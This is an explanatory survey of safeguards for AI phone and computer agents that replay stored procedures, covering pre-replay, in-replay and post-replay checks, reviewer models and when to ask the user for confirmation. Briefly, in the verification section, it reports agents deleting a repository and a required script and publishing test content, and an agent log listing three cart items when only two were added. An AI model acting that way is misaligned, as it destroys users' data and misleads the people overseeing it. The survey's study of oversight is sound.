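When an agent fails after reading a procedure, the procedure may be faulty, or it may be sound but wrong for this task. Hao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, try to tell these apart for teams of agents that share a task. Their system, DiscernMem, runs the task again twice under the same settings, once with a single memory and once with none:

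$$\text{effect of the memory} = \text{score with only that memory} - \text{score with no memory}$$

If the effect is negative, a model checks whether the task meets the conditions listed for using that memory. If it doesn't, the system keeps the memory and, where it can, adds the situation to a list of cases to avoid. If the task does meet the conditions, the model compares the two runs and looks for a specific fault. It then proposes a correction, which the system tests on the failed task and up to three earlier ones.

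Two of their cases show the difference:

- **Bad content:** A memory told an agent to drop a ball only if it was carrying the ball and the target was "reachable and valid". The agent had no way to confirm the second condition, so it kept picking up and dropping the same ball. Its score fell from 0.75 without the memory to 0.50 with it. DiscernMem deleted the condition.
- **Bad use:** Another memory said that when a film lists several directors, the agent should keep only the one directly credited. The agent applied it to a question about a film's composer and rejected the right answer, lowering the score from 1 to 0. DiscernMem left the rule alone, and it went on to help with questions about directors.

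The diagnosis matters because the wrong remedy does damage. Rewriting the rule about directors could have spoiled it for the questions it suits.

DiscernMem scored 29.15 on 60 planning problems, and Hao and colleagues report a gain of 12.76 points over having no memory. But they took the no-memory score from another paper. Their own system scored 26.43 without memories, so the memories seem to have added less than 3 points. A version that hid the conditions for use and didn't test its corrections scored 25.36, no better than having no memories. These were single runs with a small model, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

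The method also needs tasks that the software can safely repeat and score automatically, which rules out real payments.

### Making the model judge the memory first

Another approach is to make the model assess each memory before acting on it. In *MemHarness*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to compare the situation a memory came from with the current one, then keep, rewrite or reject the memory. It completed 85.2% of simulated household tasks. The same base model completed 76.4% when trained without memory, 52.0% when trained with one ordinary memory system, and 54.5% when trained with another.

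The training may matter. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) reports that simply asking a model to choose or rewrite memories for coding tasks worked less well than retrieving the most similar ones.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) reports more success without training the model. Its system keeps the original recordings, writes new guidance for a task when that seems useful, and discards the guidance afterwards. Across three benchmarks and three models, it averaged 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for an agent that read stored recordings and 49.0% for one that read stored summaries. Discarding the guidance prevents bad guidance from being reused directly, but its effects can remain in the recording of the run it influenced.

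### What the extra reasoning costs

Having the model read the old procedure is slow because it still has to reason at every step. On phone tasks that were already in memory, Bai and colleagues measured 19.0–32.2 seconds per step for agents that read their memories. DeltaReplay, which replayed about half of the steps directly, took 9.3 seconds. For a ten-step task, that is about a minute and a half instead of three to five minutes.

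Reasoning also creates new chances for error. A model may reject a procedure that doesn't fit, but it may also make a mistake while following one that does. Take the earlier example of a matcher that accepts 95% of instructions with a fitting procedure and 3% of the others. Suppose that direct replay is always right when the procedure fits and always wrong when it doesn't. Suppose also that a model reading the procedure follows 20% of the wrong ones, and silently makes its own mistake in 5% of the tasks where the procedure fits. These rates are invented, but they show how the balance changes:

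| Instructions with a fitting procedure | Silent errors with direct replay | Silent errors with reading |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | 27 | 10 |
| 300 of 1,000 | 21 | 18 |
| 500 of 1,000 | 15 | 27 |
| 800 of 1,000 | 6 | 39 |

Letting the model read the old procedure and reason at every step is safer for a user who has few stored procedures that fit their tasks, but not for one who repeats the same tasks, who is safer with direct replay. Reading would look better with a stronger model, or if the comparison included more of direct replay's own errors, since it can also enter old values or follow an outdated procedure.

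Direct replay depends entirely on its checks because no model reviews the steps as they run. In Mi and colleagues' experiment, removing any one of three other safeguards, such as the rule that discards unreliable memories, reduced success to roughly the level of an agent with no memory.

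## Which checks before, during and after a replay catch the error?

A check before the first step can stop a mistake before it does any harm, but little information is available at that point. After the last step, the system can check the actual result, but it may already have done harm, such as by sending the wrong message. Most replay systems therefore check at several points.

### Before: the starting screen and the destination

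Before a replay begins, EchoPath compares the procedure's preconditions, such as having the right document open, with the current screen. Zhao and colleagues tested this check on 50 stored procedures, using three screenshots for each:

| Screenshot | Right decision | Right decisions out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| The original starting screen | Accept | 49 |
| A screen from the same run, after some optional opening steps | Accept | 46 |
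| A screen that doesn't fit the procedure | Reject | 39 |

EchoPath accepted 11 of the 50 screens that didn't fit. With so few cases, the true rate of false acceptance could plausibly be between about 13% and 35%.

The test was also fairly easy, because most of the unsuitable screens came from a different app. A harder test would use the right app with the wrong document open. However, accepting a bad starting screen doesn't always lead to a silent failure, because the replay may stop when it can't find its next button. The test used single screenshots, so it doesn't show how many of the 11 replays would have continued.

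Even a perfect check of the starting screen can't show what a procedure will do. For example, archiving an email and deleting it both start from the inbox.

The system in *PhoneCLI* (Jiang, Xu and Huang, 2026) checks the destination instead. Before any user gives it a task, it explores each app for about ten minutes, tapping elements one by one and recording which screen each tap opens. A model describes every screen. The software then creates commands that restart the app and tap fixed positions to reach a particular screen.

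These commands only navigate. If the user asks for a 5 pm calendar event called "work", a command opens the new-event form, and the model fills it in and saves the event.

PhoneCLI calls a model twice before it runs a command. In the first call, the model chooses a command from a list. In the second, it reads a description of the screen the command leads to and judges whether that screen fits the task. If it doesn't, the ordinary agent does the task.

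This check can reject a command that leads to the deletion page when the user wants to archive something, but it can't catch a wrong name or amount because nobody has entered one yet. It also compares the task with the model's stored description of the screen, so it can give the wrong result if that description is wrong.

Jiang and colleagues didn't measure how many wrong commands the second call stops, but one experiment suggests it misses some. They raised the limit on explored screens from 50 to 100, which gave the model a longer list of commands to choose from. Success fell from 95.7% to 78.3% in the Settings app and from 77.8% to 66.7% in the Clock app, or about seven tasks in all. They think the longer list led to more wrong choices, which would mean the destination check didn't catch them all.

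### During: four levels of mismatch in SkillDroid

SkillDroid compares the screen with the recording before each step and sorts any difference into one of four levels:

| Level | What the software finds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| None | The screen matches the recording | Continues, and requires an element score of at least 0.5 |
| Minor | The app is right, but some elements have shifted | Continues, and requires a score of only 0.3 |
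| Moderate | The app is right, but an unexpected dialog has appeared | Taps a button such as "Allow", "OK" or "Skip", then continues |
| Major | The phone shows a different app | Stops the replay and falls back |

Chen and colleagues triggered an unexpected dialog in four rounds, and SkillDroid dealt with all four. But tapping "Allow" or "OK" also approves the action in the dialog, so tapping "OK" on "Delete all 40 messages?" deletes them. Chen and colleagues don't describe a step for reading the question first.

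The minor level has another weakness: it relaxes the element check just when the screen has started to differ from the recording. Suppose a stored step taps "Delete" to remove one draft, and the software recorded all six features of that button. The button is now missing, but the same toolbar has another "Delete" button, which empties the whole folder. It matches the recording only in its text, class and parent element:

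$$\text{score} = \frac{0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10}{1.00} = 0.40$$

This score is below the strict threshold of 0.5, so SkillDroid would normally call the model for help. At the minor level the threshold is only 0.3, so the score passes and the replay empties the folder. The relaxed threshold is most dangerous when the right button is missing, because if that button were there and unchanged, it would score higher and the software would select it.

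The strict threshold offers less protection when the recording has gaps, because the score counts only recorded features. About 27% of SkillDroid's stored element descriptions lacked the developer's identifier, which has a weight of 0.40. Without it, the wrong "Delete" button scores 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67 and passes even the strict threshold.

Some elements have no recorded text or accessibility description either. That leaves the class, the parent and the position, with a combined weight of 0.25. Any neighbouring element of the same class then scores 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80.

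Chen and colleagues report that SkillDroid found an element to tap in 296 of 325 attempts, excluding steps that it skipped as outdated. This figure doesn't measure how often the element was the right one. Their final checks suggest that any wrong taps in completed replays did no lasting harm.

### During: separate rules for each action

SkillDroid's screen checks compare the phone with the recording, so they can't tell whether a step suits the new request. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Get Experience from Practice*, propose AgentRR, a design in which small, separate *check functions* can block an unsafe action. They describe four kinds:

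- **Order of steps:** The agent may not pay until the user has confirmed. The check can read the screen or block the payment request on the network.
- **Preconditions:** The agent may not fill in a form field until it has correctly filled in the fields it depends on.
- **Values:** The values that the agent enters must agree with the user's task.
- **Fixed limits:** Some rules must hold in every replay, such as how many times the agent may repeat a step.

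The value check could stop a replay that is about to send 40 euros to Anna when the user asked to send 25 euros to Ben. Blocking the request on the network works even if the software misreads the screen.

A check function can be code that the user writes, code that a model drafts from the user's description, or a plain-language rule that a second model applies. Feng and colleagues want users to audit these functions before trusting them, and want the functions to be much smaller than the agent's model.

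An audited rule can still be incomplete. For example, "Never pay without confirmation" allows a payment to the wrong person named Anna if the user confirms without noticing. The value check can also miss an error. If one model misreads 25 euros as 52 and supplies that number to both the replay and the check, the values will match.

### During: replay, adapt or discard each step

DeltaReplay, the phone system by Bai and colleagues, makes a fresh decision at every step:

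1. It compares the current screen with the recorded one. The screens match if their text and layout are both similar enough, or if a simpler text comparison gives at least 80 out of 100.
2. If they match, it looks for the element that plays the same role as the one in the recording.
3. If it finds that element and the step contains no old value, it *replays* the step.
4. If the step contains an old value, it *adapts* the step by putting in the new one.
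5. If the screen doesn't match, it looks for up to eight recorded steps whose screens match more closely. A model chooses one of them or rejects them all.
6. In every other case it *discards* the recorded step, and the model chooses an action as if it had no memory.

If the model then takes the same action as the recording, the replay can resume, so one unsuitable step doesn't force the system to abandon the rest. DeltaReplay also avoids repeating a stored action if the screen hasn't changed, since the first attempt may have failed without reporting an error.

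The screen comparison is fairly loose. Two chats in the same app share a layout and perhaps much of their text, so they could match even though they belong to different people. DeltaReplay then relies on its rules for old values to catch the difference.

#### Results by how well the memory fits

Bai and colleagues tested DeltaReplay on one task from each of AndroidWorld's 116 templates. Its memory held 42 successful runs, recorded beforehand on other versions of the tasks. The table compares DeltaReplay with an agent that had no memory and one that read similar recordings in its prompt. All three used the same model.

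| Closest recording in memory | Tasks | No memory | Recordings in the prompt | DeltaReplay | Steps DeltaReplay took from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same task | 20 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% | 56.1% |
| The same kind of task with different values | 22 | 63.6% | 77.3% | 86.4% | 56.3% |
| Another task in the same app | 48 | 39.6% | 25.0% | 41.7% | 10.1% |
| Nothing from that app | 26 | 30.8% | 11.5% | 34.6% | 0% |
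| All tasks | 116 | 49.1% | 41.4% | 56.9% | 21.8% |

When the memory held nothing from the app, DeltaReplay left every step to the model, like the agent without memory, so the one-task difference in that row is chance. The gain in the row above is also only one task, so DeltaReplay didn't clearly help there, but it avoided the losses of the agent that read the recordings.

The gains came mainly from the 42 tasks with a closely related recording. DeltaReplay completed eight of these that the agent without memory failed, and failed one that the other agent completed. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time.

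In this test, DeltaReplay used the benchmark's own labels to find related recordings and told the model what kind of recording it was given. An assistant in real use would have to work this out from the instruction and could choose the wrong procedure.

Another model judged from screenshots whether each task had succeeded. Its judgments matched those of AndroidWorld's own checkers on 248 of the 271 runs where Bai and colleagues could compare them.

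They also tested 60 tasks in Chinese apps on a real phone, leaving out payments and other tasks with real-world side effects. Success rose from 41.7% to 58.3% with the stronger model and from 23.3% to 48.3% with the smaller one. For 15 of these tasks, the memory held only an easier task with the same first steps. The agents without memory completed none of the 15, while DeltaReplay completed seven with the stronger model and five with the smaller one.

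Part of this gain may be luck. Those 15 tasks were in that group because both agents had failed them, so a second attempt without memory might also have completed a few.

#### What happens without the checks

Bai and colleagues then removed parts of the system and repeated the 22 tasks whose recordings had different values:

| Version | Tasks completed | Model calls per step |
|---|---|---|
| Replays the recording exactly | 9.1% | 0 |
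| Adapts steps, but can't discard them and doesn't check the screen | 45.5% | 0.17 |
| Has no memory | 63.6% | 2.11 |
| Full DeltaReplay | 86.4% | 1.00 |

Finding the buttons again and replacing old values raised the number of completed tasks from two to ten, but an agent with no memory completed 14. Only the full system, which could reject a recorded step and let the model act instead, completed more, with 19.

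The checks mattered even more when the recording came from another task in the same app. On 30 such tasks, the full system completed 50.0% and the agent without memory 43.3%. Removing the screen check and the model that rejects unsuitable steps cut the full system's success rate to 20.0%. Each of these tests removed two safeguards at once, so the results don't show which one matters more.

#### Auditing individual steps

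A task can succeed despite a bad step, so Bai and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5.1 judge 150 individual steps. They gave it the goal and the screens before and after each action, but did not indicate whether the action came from memory.

| How DeltaReplay chose the step | Correct | No effect | Harmful | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed | 41 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Adapted or borrowed from another task | 39 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
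| Left to the model | 37 | 6 | 6 | 1 |

A step is "harmful" if it used the wrong element or content, or went in the wrong direction. Harmful steps are the closest to silent failures, though the agent may have corrected some of them later. Steps from memory were harmful in 5 of 100 cases, and the model's own steps in 6 of 50. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the model also had to handle the harder steps.

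Borrowed steps were the least reliable, with only 20 of 30 correct. No human checked the labels.

#### A limit on the damage

Bai and colleagues prove a lower bound on how DeltaReplay compares with the same agent without memory. They give each step a usefulness between 0 and 1 and divide the steps into three groups:

- If the system discards the recorded step, the model acts as it would have without memory, so the difference is zero.
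- If the system accepts a recorded step that fits, usefulness changes by *g* on average. This happens in a share *p* of all steps.
- If the system accepts a recorded step that doesn't fit, it loses at most 1. This happens in a share *δ* of all steps, which is the false-acceptance rate.

Adding these together gives:

$$\text{average change per step} \ge p\,g - \delta$$

Suppose the system correctly accepts 40% of steps and gains 0.05 on each, but wrongly accepts 3%. The lower bound is 0.40 × 0.05 − 0.03 = −0.01, so in the worst case the memory does slightly more harm than good. If accepting a suitable step never hurts, the average loss can't exceed *δ*.

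The bound compares the two agents on the same screens, one step at a time. In a real task, one wrong step can put the agent on a screen it would never otherwise have reached, where every later step is harder. The bound also scores mistakes on a scale from 0 to 1, so paying the wrong person counts as at most 1, however large the payment. Bai and colleagues don't measure *δ* directly, so the proof doesn't show that DeltaReplay is safe for any particular task.

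### After: checking the device and the screen

The most direct check after a replay is to look up what changed on the device. For their experiments, Chen and colleagues wrote checkers that look up contacts and calendar events in the phone's databases and read WiFi and font settings from the system. These checks don't depend on how the screen looks, but the alarm checker reads the Clock app's screen and the note checker looks for the note's title on screen.

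Each checker also tests a narrow condition. If the user wants to delete Anna Berg from the contacts, the checker searches for her name, so it wouldn't detect that the replay had deleted Anna Bergman as well.

Prewritten checkers can also stop working when developers change the surrounding software. In Bai and colleagues' setup, AndroidWorld's checkers couldn't score 41 of the 116 tasks. In 25 of those, the checker was built to receive the agent's answer through a part of AndroidWorld that their agents didn't use.

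PhoneCLI uses a *landing check*, which doesn't require a separate checker for each task. After a command runs, PhoneCLI compares the elements on the screen with those it recorded while exploring the app. If the phone is clearly on an unrelated screen, PhoneCLI restarts the app and lets the ordinary agent do the task.

Without the landing check, PhoneCLI's success rate fell from 63.0% to 50.7%, the same as the ordinary agent's. This suggests that undetected wrong landings can cancel out the benefit of replay. But removing any one of four other parts lowered the success rate at least as much, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the landing check alone. Jiang and colleagues also ran each task only once per version.

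The landing check compares the screen with the command's intended destination, not with what the user wanted, so it passes when the model chooses the wrong command and that command works. Restarting the app is a good remedy only because the commands just navigate.

### After: asking a model to judge the result

Unlike a landing check, a model can compare the result with the user's request. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, tested this on programming tasks with seven models. (This is not the group behind Agentic Plan Caching.) In some versions, the agent had to recheck its own work before finishing. In others, a separate, cheaper model inspected the files, ran its own tests and sent its findings back to the agent.

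| Check | Success on Terminal-Bench | Success on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| No added check | 55.1% | 70.9% |
| Agent rechecks its own work (eight versions) | 55.8–61.1% | 70.4–77.2% |
| Separate model reviews the work (four versions) | 62.0–64.6% | 74.9–77.5% |

The separate review added at most 25% to the cost. Rejecting the agent's work and making it continue added about 50–75%.

The reviewer helped most when it tried something the agent hadn't. In one task, the agent wrote a pattern for finding dates in a log file and tested it successfully. The reviewer then tried a line where the date came before the IP address, and the pattern missed the date. The agent then fixed the pattern.

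Even with the best review, more than a third of the Terminal-Bench tasks and more than a fifth of the SWE-bench tasks failed. Extra rounds of review helped only a little. With one version, success on Terminal-Bench rose from 62.7% after one round to 65.6% after two and 66.1% after four. Some tasks failed for reasons other than a missed fault. In one case the reviewer found the fault, but the agent ran out of time to fix it.

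Checking can itself do damage. One agent deleted a repository to prepare for another test and, in doing so, deleted a script the task required. Another published test content while rechecking its work and did not remove it. An assistant could make a similar mistake by submitting a form again to see whether it works.

These results may not carry over to phones and desktops. A reviewer can run a program many times with different inputs, but on a phone or desktop it can't resend a payment as a test, and it may have only the final screen to judge from.

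Judging individual phone actions also seems difficult. In *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) collected 100 pairs of actions an agent could take next, most of them just after a mistake. They determined the better action in each pair by letting 12 agents continue from both. A model trained to score such actions chose the better one in 52% of the pairs, barely better than chance, although it had reached 91.5% on an earlier test.

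### Does fallback guarantee a minimum success rate?

Jiang and colleagues say that PhoneCLI has a "guaranteed floor". The ordinary agent takes over if no command fits, if the destination check rejects the command, or if the landing check fails. They conclude that PhoneCLI can never succeed less often than that agent.

This holds only for failures that the software detects. If a wrong command passes both checks, nothing triggers the fallback.

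PhoneCLI completed 27 tasks that the ordinary agent had failed, but failed 10 that the ordinary agent had completed. The PhoneCLI paper attributes six of those ten losses to the added system. In two of the six, the model wrongly classified the task as one that a command alone would complete. In the other four, the command reached the wrong screen or the agent failed to fill in the form afterwards. The remaining four of the ten losses involved no replay and were probably due to chance.

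PhoneCLI still did better overall with all three models tested, though with the strongest, Kimi-K3, the gain was only about one task in 138. Four of the reduced versions scored between 47.1% and 50.0%, below the ordinary agent's 50.7%, even though they could still fall back. The differences are small enough to be chance, but they don't support a guarantee that the ability to fall back prevents worse results.

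Detecting the failure may not be enough either, because the agent then has to continue from wherever the replay left it. Lim and colleagues tested this by restoring Android phones to 312 points where an agent had just made its first mistake. Different agents then took over. The table shows how often five of them completed the task:

| Agent | From a clean start | Just before the mistake | Just after the mistake |
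|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B | 56.7% | 40.4% | 27.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50.0% | 47.1% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 62.2% | 58.3% |
| Gemini Flash 3.8 | 58.7% | 58.3% | 61.5% |
| MobileRun | 79.8% | 69.9% | 67.0% |

Of the 16 agents tested, 14 did worse when they started after the mistake than from a clean start, though a few only slightly. Some also did worse when they started just before the mistake, probably because they had to continue from a situation another agent had created. Going back one step raised success by 8.8 percentage points when the mistake came after at most three steps, but by only 3.4 points when it came after seven or more.

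Starting again from a clean state is therefore often better than continuing, if the replay has changed nothing permanent. PhoneCLI does this when its landing check fails. SkillDroid instead continues from the middle of the task, and it still completed 22 of the 29 tasks in which it abandoned a replay. But those tasks were short, and the model received a list of completed steps.

The effect on success can be written as a sum over all tasks:

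$$\text{change in success} = p\,g - w\,b - d\,(b - b')$$

Here *b* is the ordinary agent's success rate. A share *p* of tasks has a correct replay, which raises the success rate on those tasks by *g*. A share *w* has a wrong replay that no check detects, and these tasks all fail. A share *d* has a wrong replay that a check detects, and the agent then succeeds at a rate of *b*′. Jiang and colleagues' guarantee holds only if *w* is zero, *b*′ equals *b* and *g* is not negative.

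Suppose 60% of tasks have a correct replay, which raises success on them by 5 percentage points and overall success by 3.0 points. The ordinary agent succeeds 70% of the time, but only 50% of the time after a failed replay. Checks catch a wrong replay in 5% of tasks, and the agent's lower success rate on these reduces overall success by 1.0 point. Checks miss a wrong replay in another 2% of tasks, which all fail, reducing overall success by 1.4 points. The net gain is 0.6 points. If the checks miss a wrong replay in 4% of tasks instead, replay lowers overall success by 0.8 points, and the assistant would do better without it.

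### Which checks catch which errors

No study has tested all these checks against the same set of errors. The table shows which errors each check could catch, judging by how it works. "Yes" means the check looks for that kind of error, though it may miss some.

| Check | Wrong procedure | Wrong app | Wrong or old value | Wrong on-screen target | Procedure out of date | Repeated action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
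| Starting screen (EchoPath) | Only if it starts elsewhere | Only if it starts elsewhere | No | No | Only if the screen changed | No |
| Destination (PhoneCLI) | Yes | Only if the request makes the app clear | No | No | No | No |
| Screen and element match (SkillDroid) | No | No | No | Sometimes | Only if the screen changed | No |
| Values against the request (AgentRR) | No | No | Yes | If the screen shows the name | No | With a limit on repeats |
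| Landing screen (PhoneCLI) | No | No | No | If it opens an unrelated screen | Only if the screen changed | No |
| Device data (SkillDroid's checkers) | Yes | If it looks in the right app | Yes | Yes, for the item it looks up | No | If it counts the results |
| Separate model reviewing the result | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the difference is visible | Rarely | If both results are visible |

The out-of-date column has the weakest protection, because an old expense form that still opens looks just as it did in the recording.

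Combining checks helps, but less than simple multiplication suggests. Suppose the landing check and a reviewing model each miss 10% of wrong replays. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%. But if both read the same screen, they can fail for the same reason. The correct calculation is:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses, given that the first missed})$$

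Suppose that in 8 of every 100 wrong replays, the final screen looks correct. For example, a chat header might shorten both "Anna Berg" and "Anna Bergman" to "Anna Ber…". Both checks miss all eight. The second check therefore misses about 80% of the errors that got past the first, and together they miss about 8% of all errors, rather than the 1% expected if they missed errors independently.

Lim and colleagues' test of paired actions shows the same effect with real models. Five phone agents each chose the better action in 52–60% of the 100 pairs. All five were wrong on 18 pairs, compared with about 2 if their mistakes had been unrelated.

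A check that uses a different source of information is more likely to catch what the others miss. In the example with the two Annas, a third look at the shortened name wouldn't help, but the messaging app's record of the recipient's phone number would show the mistake.

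## When should the assistant ask the user to confirm?

Only the user knows for certain which Anna the instruction refers to. But asking takes the user's time, and it helps only if the question shows the mistake and the user notices it.

### What the question has to show

Suppose the user types "Send Ben 25 euros", and the assistant makes four mistakes. It picks the procedure for requesting money instead of sending it, opens the bank app instead of the payment app, keeps an old amount of 40 euros, and taps Benjamin's row instead of Ben's. It could ask the user at three different points:

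- **Confirming the match**, before the replay starts. The user sees which procedure and app the assistant has chosen, but no amount or recipient.
- **Confirming the values**, once the slots are full. The user sees the old amount. The name looks right, because the assistant extracted "Ben" correctly and will tap the wrong row later.
- **Confirming the last irreversible step**, just before the tap that takes effect. The user can see all four mistakes if the software reads the details from the live screen.

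| Question | Wrong procedure | Wrong app | Old amount | Wrong row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Use 'Request money' in the bank app?" | Shown | Shown | Hidden | Hidden |
| "Ben, 40 euros. Correct?" | Hidden | Hidden | Shown | Hidden |
| "Request 40 euros from Benjamin Weiss in the bank app?" | Shown | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| "Proceed?" | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

A prompt that only asks "Proceed?" looks the same whether the replay is right or wrong, so the user has nothing to compare with the request. Asking the user to confirm only which procedure was matched has a milder form of this problem. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan can't catch a wrong value in one of its steps.

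The wording of the question also has to come from what the screen shows. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, describe a participant who was ordering food through an agent. The agent's log listed three added items, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. Similarly, an assistant that built its question from the stored slots would ask about Ben while the screen shows Benjamin.

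Asking only at the last step can be too late for smaller choices. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), OpenAI's Operator asked before sensitive actions such as placing an order, but participants were still frustrated when it chose among several valid options without consulting them.

Users will miss some errors even when the assistant asks a good question. For example, if the electricity company has changed its bank account, the user probably won't recognise the old number as wrong.

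### A rule for when to ask

A question is worth asking if the loss it prevents, on average, is larger than the cost of the interruption:

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

Here *p* is the chance that the replay is wrong, *d* is the chance that the user spots the error when asked, *L* is the loss if the error goes through, and *c* is the cost of interrupting. Suppose *p* is 2%, *d* is 60% and an interruption costs the user 10 cents' worth of time:

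| Task | Loss if wrong | Average loss prevented | Cost of asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 40 euros | 0.02 × 0.60 × 40 = 0.48 euros | 0.10 euros | Yes |
| Alarm | 2 euros | 0.02 × 0.60 × 2 = 0.024 euros | 0.10 euros | No |

With these figures, asking pays off for any loss above about 8.30 euros.

The weak point is *p*, the error rate, which nobody has measured well. Asking before the payment is worthwhile if more than 0.42% of replays are wrong. SkillDroid's 79 correct replays are too few to show whether the error rate is above that threshold, because it could still be anywhere from zero to about 4%.

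For longer tasks, the assistant also has to decide how often to ask. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025; not the group behind SHIELDA) extends Eric Horvitz's earlier work on single decisions of this kind. Frequent checks take time, but so does finding an early mistake and redoing everything after it. The paper's model picks the checkpoints with the lowest expected total time.

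In a test, 48 people supervised a simulated agent. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with the model's checkpoints, compared with 265 seconds when people checked only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred the checkpoints. Checkpoints cut task time by about 29% when the mistake came early but added 4.5% when it came late.

These results don't transfer directly to replay. The simulated agent got only 87.5–93% of its steps right, and at 91% per step, a 12-step task would succeed about a third of the time without help. The model measures loss only in time, so a payment to the wrong person counts only as the minutes needed to redo it. In the model, users also always judge correctly when asked (*d* = 100%). Zhou and colleagues suggest adding other kinds of loss and always checking high-stakes actions.

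### How many errors do people catch?

The most direct evidence comes from Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They asked 80 volunteers to each approve or reject 12 agent actions. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set. In one example, the user wants to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices, but the agent has attached a file with the raw data.

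Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of question. The last column applies the results to the 40-euro payment, assuming a 2% error rate and valuing the user's time at 22 euros an hour. At that hourly rate, the shortest question costs 10 cents.

| What the question showed | Bad actions caught | Good actions rejected | Median time | Average gain from asking about the payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 s | 0.26 euros |
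| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 s | 0.31 euros |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 s | 0.30 euros |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 s | 0.40 euros |

More information helped people catch more errors but took longer to read. After adjustment, the last version reduced wrong approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. This difference could be due to chance, since the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

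Rejecting a good action also makes work for the user, who has to repeat the request or do the task by hand. If that work costs one euro each time, the gains in the last column fall to between 18 and 27 cents.

Most of the bad actions in this study were harder to spot than a wrong recipient, because the volunteers had to connect the action with earlier steps. When the problem was visible in the action itself, they caught 30 of 40 with the log and 33 of 40 with the organised version. But half of the actions were bad, so the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious. Someone whose assistant is right 98% of the time will probably look less carefully.

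Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent that shows its plan, actions and screenshots. In their first study, participants asked it how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. For six participants, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and used an estimate. Only three of them noticed.

In a later study, 12 people judged finished tasks, half of which had a wrong answer. They used either the ordinary display or a new one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The reported averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. But the new display made them more confident about the wrong answers they accepted. Their average confidence in those answers was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary display. They had been told to look for mistakes and spent nearly four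 minutes on each task, far longer than most people would spend confirming a payment.

In an earlier comparison of displays, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. This is a concern for replay because a procedure that worked before will nearly always look reasonable, even when it doesn't fit the new request.

Two other studies support the same conclusion. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised agents. They ran tests and looked over the results, but none of these checks brought out the particular evidence needed to reveal a silent defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, even though the share of defects they found varied widely.

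Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the SkillDroid group), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The strategy more reliably affected how often people encountered a problematic action than whether they managed to correct it.

The 60% in the payment example is therefore plausible for people who are paying attention. It may be too high for everyday use.

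### Approval by habit

People pay less attention as the questions become familiar. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. An assistant that learns from past approvals could wrongly treat these approvals as a sign of trust and ask even less often.

Other users turn off requests for confirmation. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative, for example because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. The reports only cover things that went wrong, so they don't show how often approval works.

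If habit lowers *d* from 60% to 10%, a question about the 40-euro payment prevents an average loss of only 8 cents, which is less than its assumed cost of 10 cents. The question might still break even, because a reflexive click takes less time than a real check, but the user would miss nine of every ten errors.

The rule also treats each question separately, although questions affect one another. If the assistant asks about every alarm, the user may get used to tapping "Yes" and tap it even when a payment is wrong. The harm from an unnecessary question therefore includes the errors that the user misses later.

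*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting works for mistakes they can see happening, but a replay may finish before they notice anything.

A developer could measure *d* in ordinary use. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and recording whether the user catches them. If the planted error were in a payment, the software would have to block that payment even if the user approved it.

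### What OpenAI and Microsoft advise

OpenAI's *Computer use* documentation tells developers to let the agent do as much safe work as it can, then ask immediately before the next risky action. The question should explain the action, the risk and how the agent will use any data. The documentation sorts actions into three groups:

| What the agent should do | Examples |
|---|---|
| Hand control to the user | The final step of a password change; getting past a browser's security warning |
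| Always ask just before acting | Deleting data; sending or posting anything for the user; making a payment; changing who can access a file |
| Go ahead if the user's original request allows it | Logging in to a site the user named; uploading, moving or renaming files |

Although the agent should generally ask late, it should ask before typing sensitive data into a form, because a website may receive the data before the user presses "Submit".

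In the two examples, these groups lead to the same answers as the rule: the assistant should ask about the payment but not about the alarm. But the groups depend mainly on how much harm an action could do, not on how likely the replay is to be wrong. An assistant that follows them would ask before every message, including the same "On my way" to the same person each evening. The user could then get into the habit of approving without reading.

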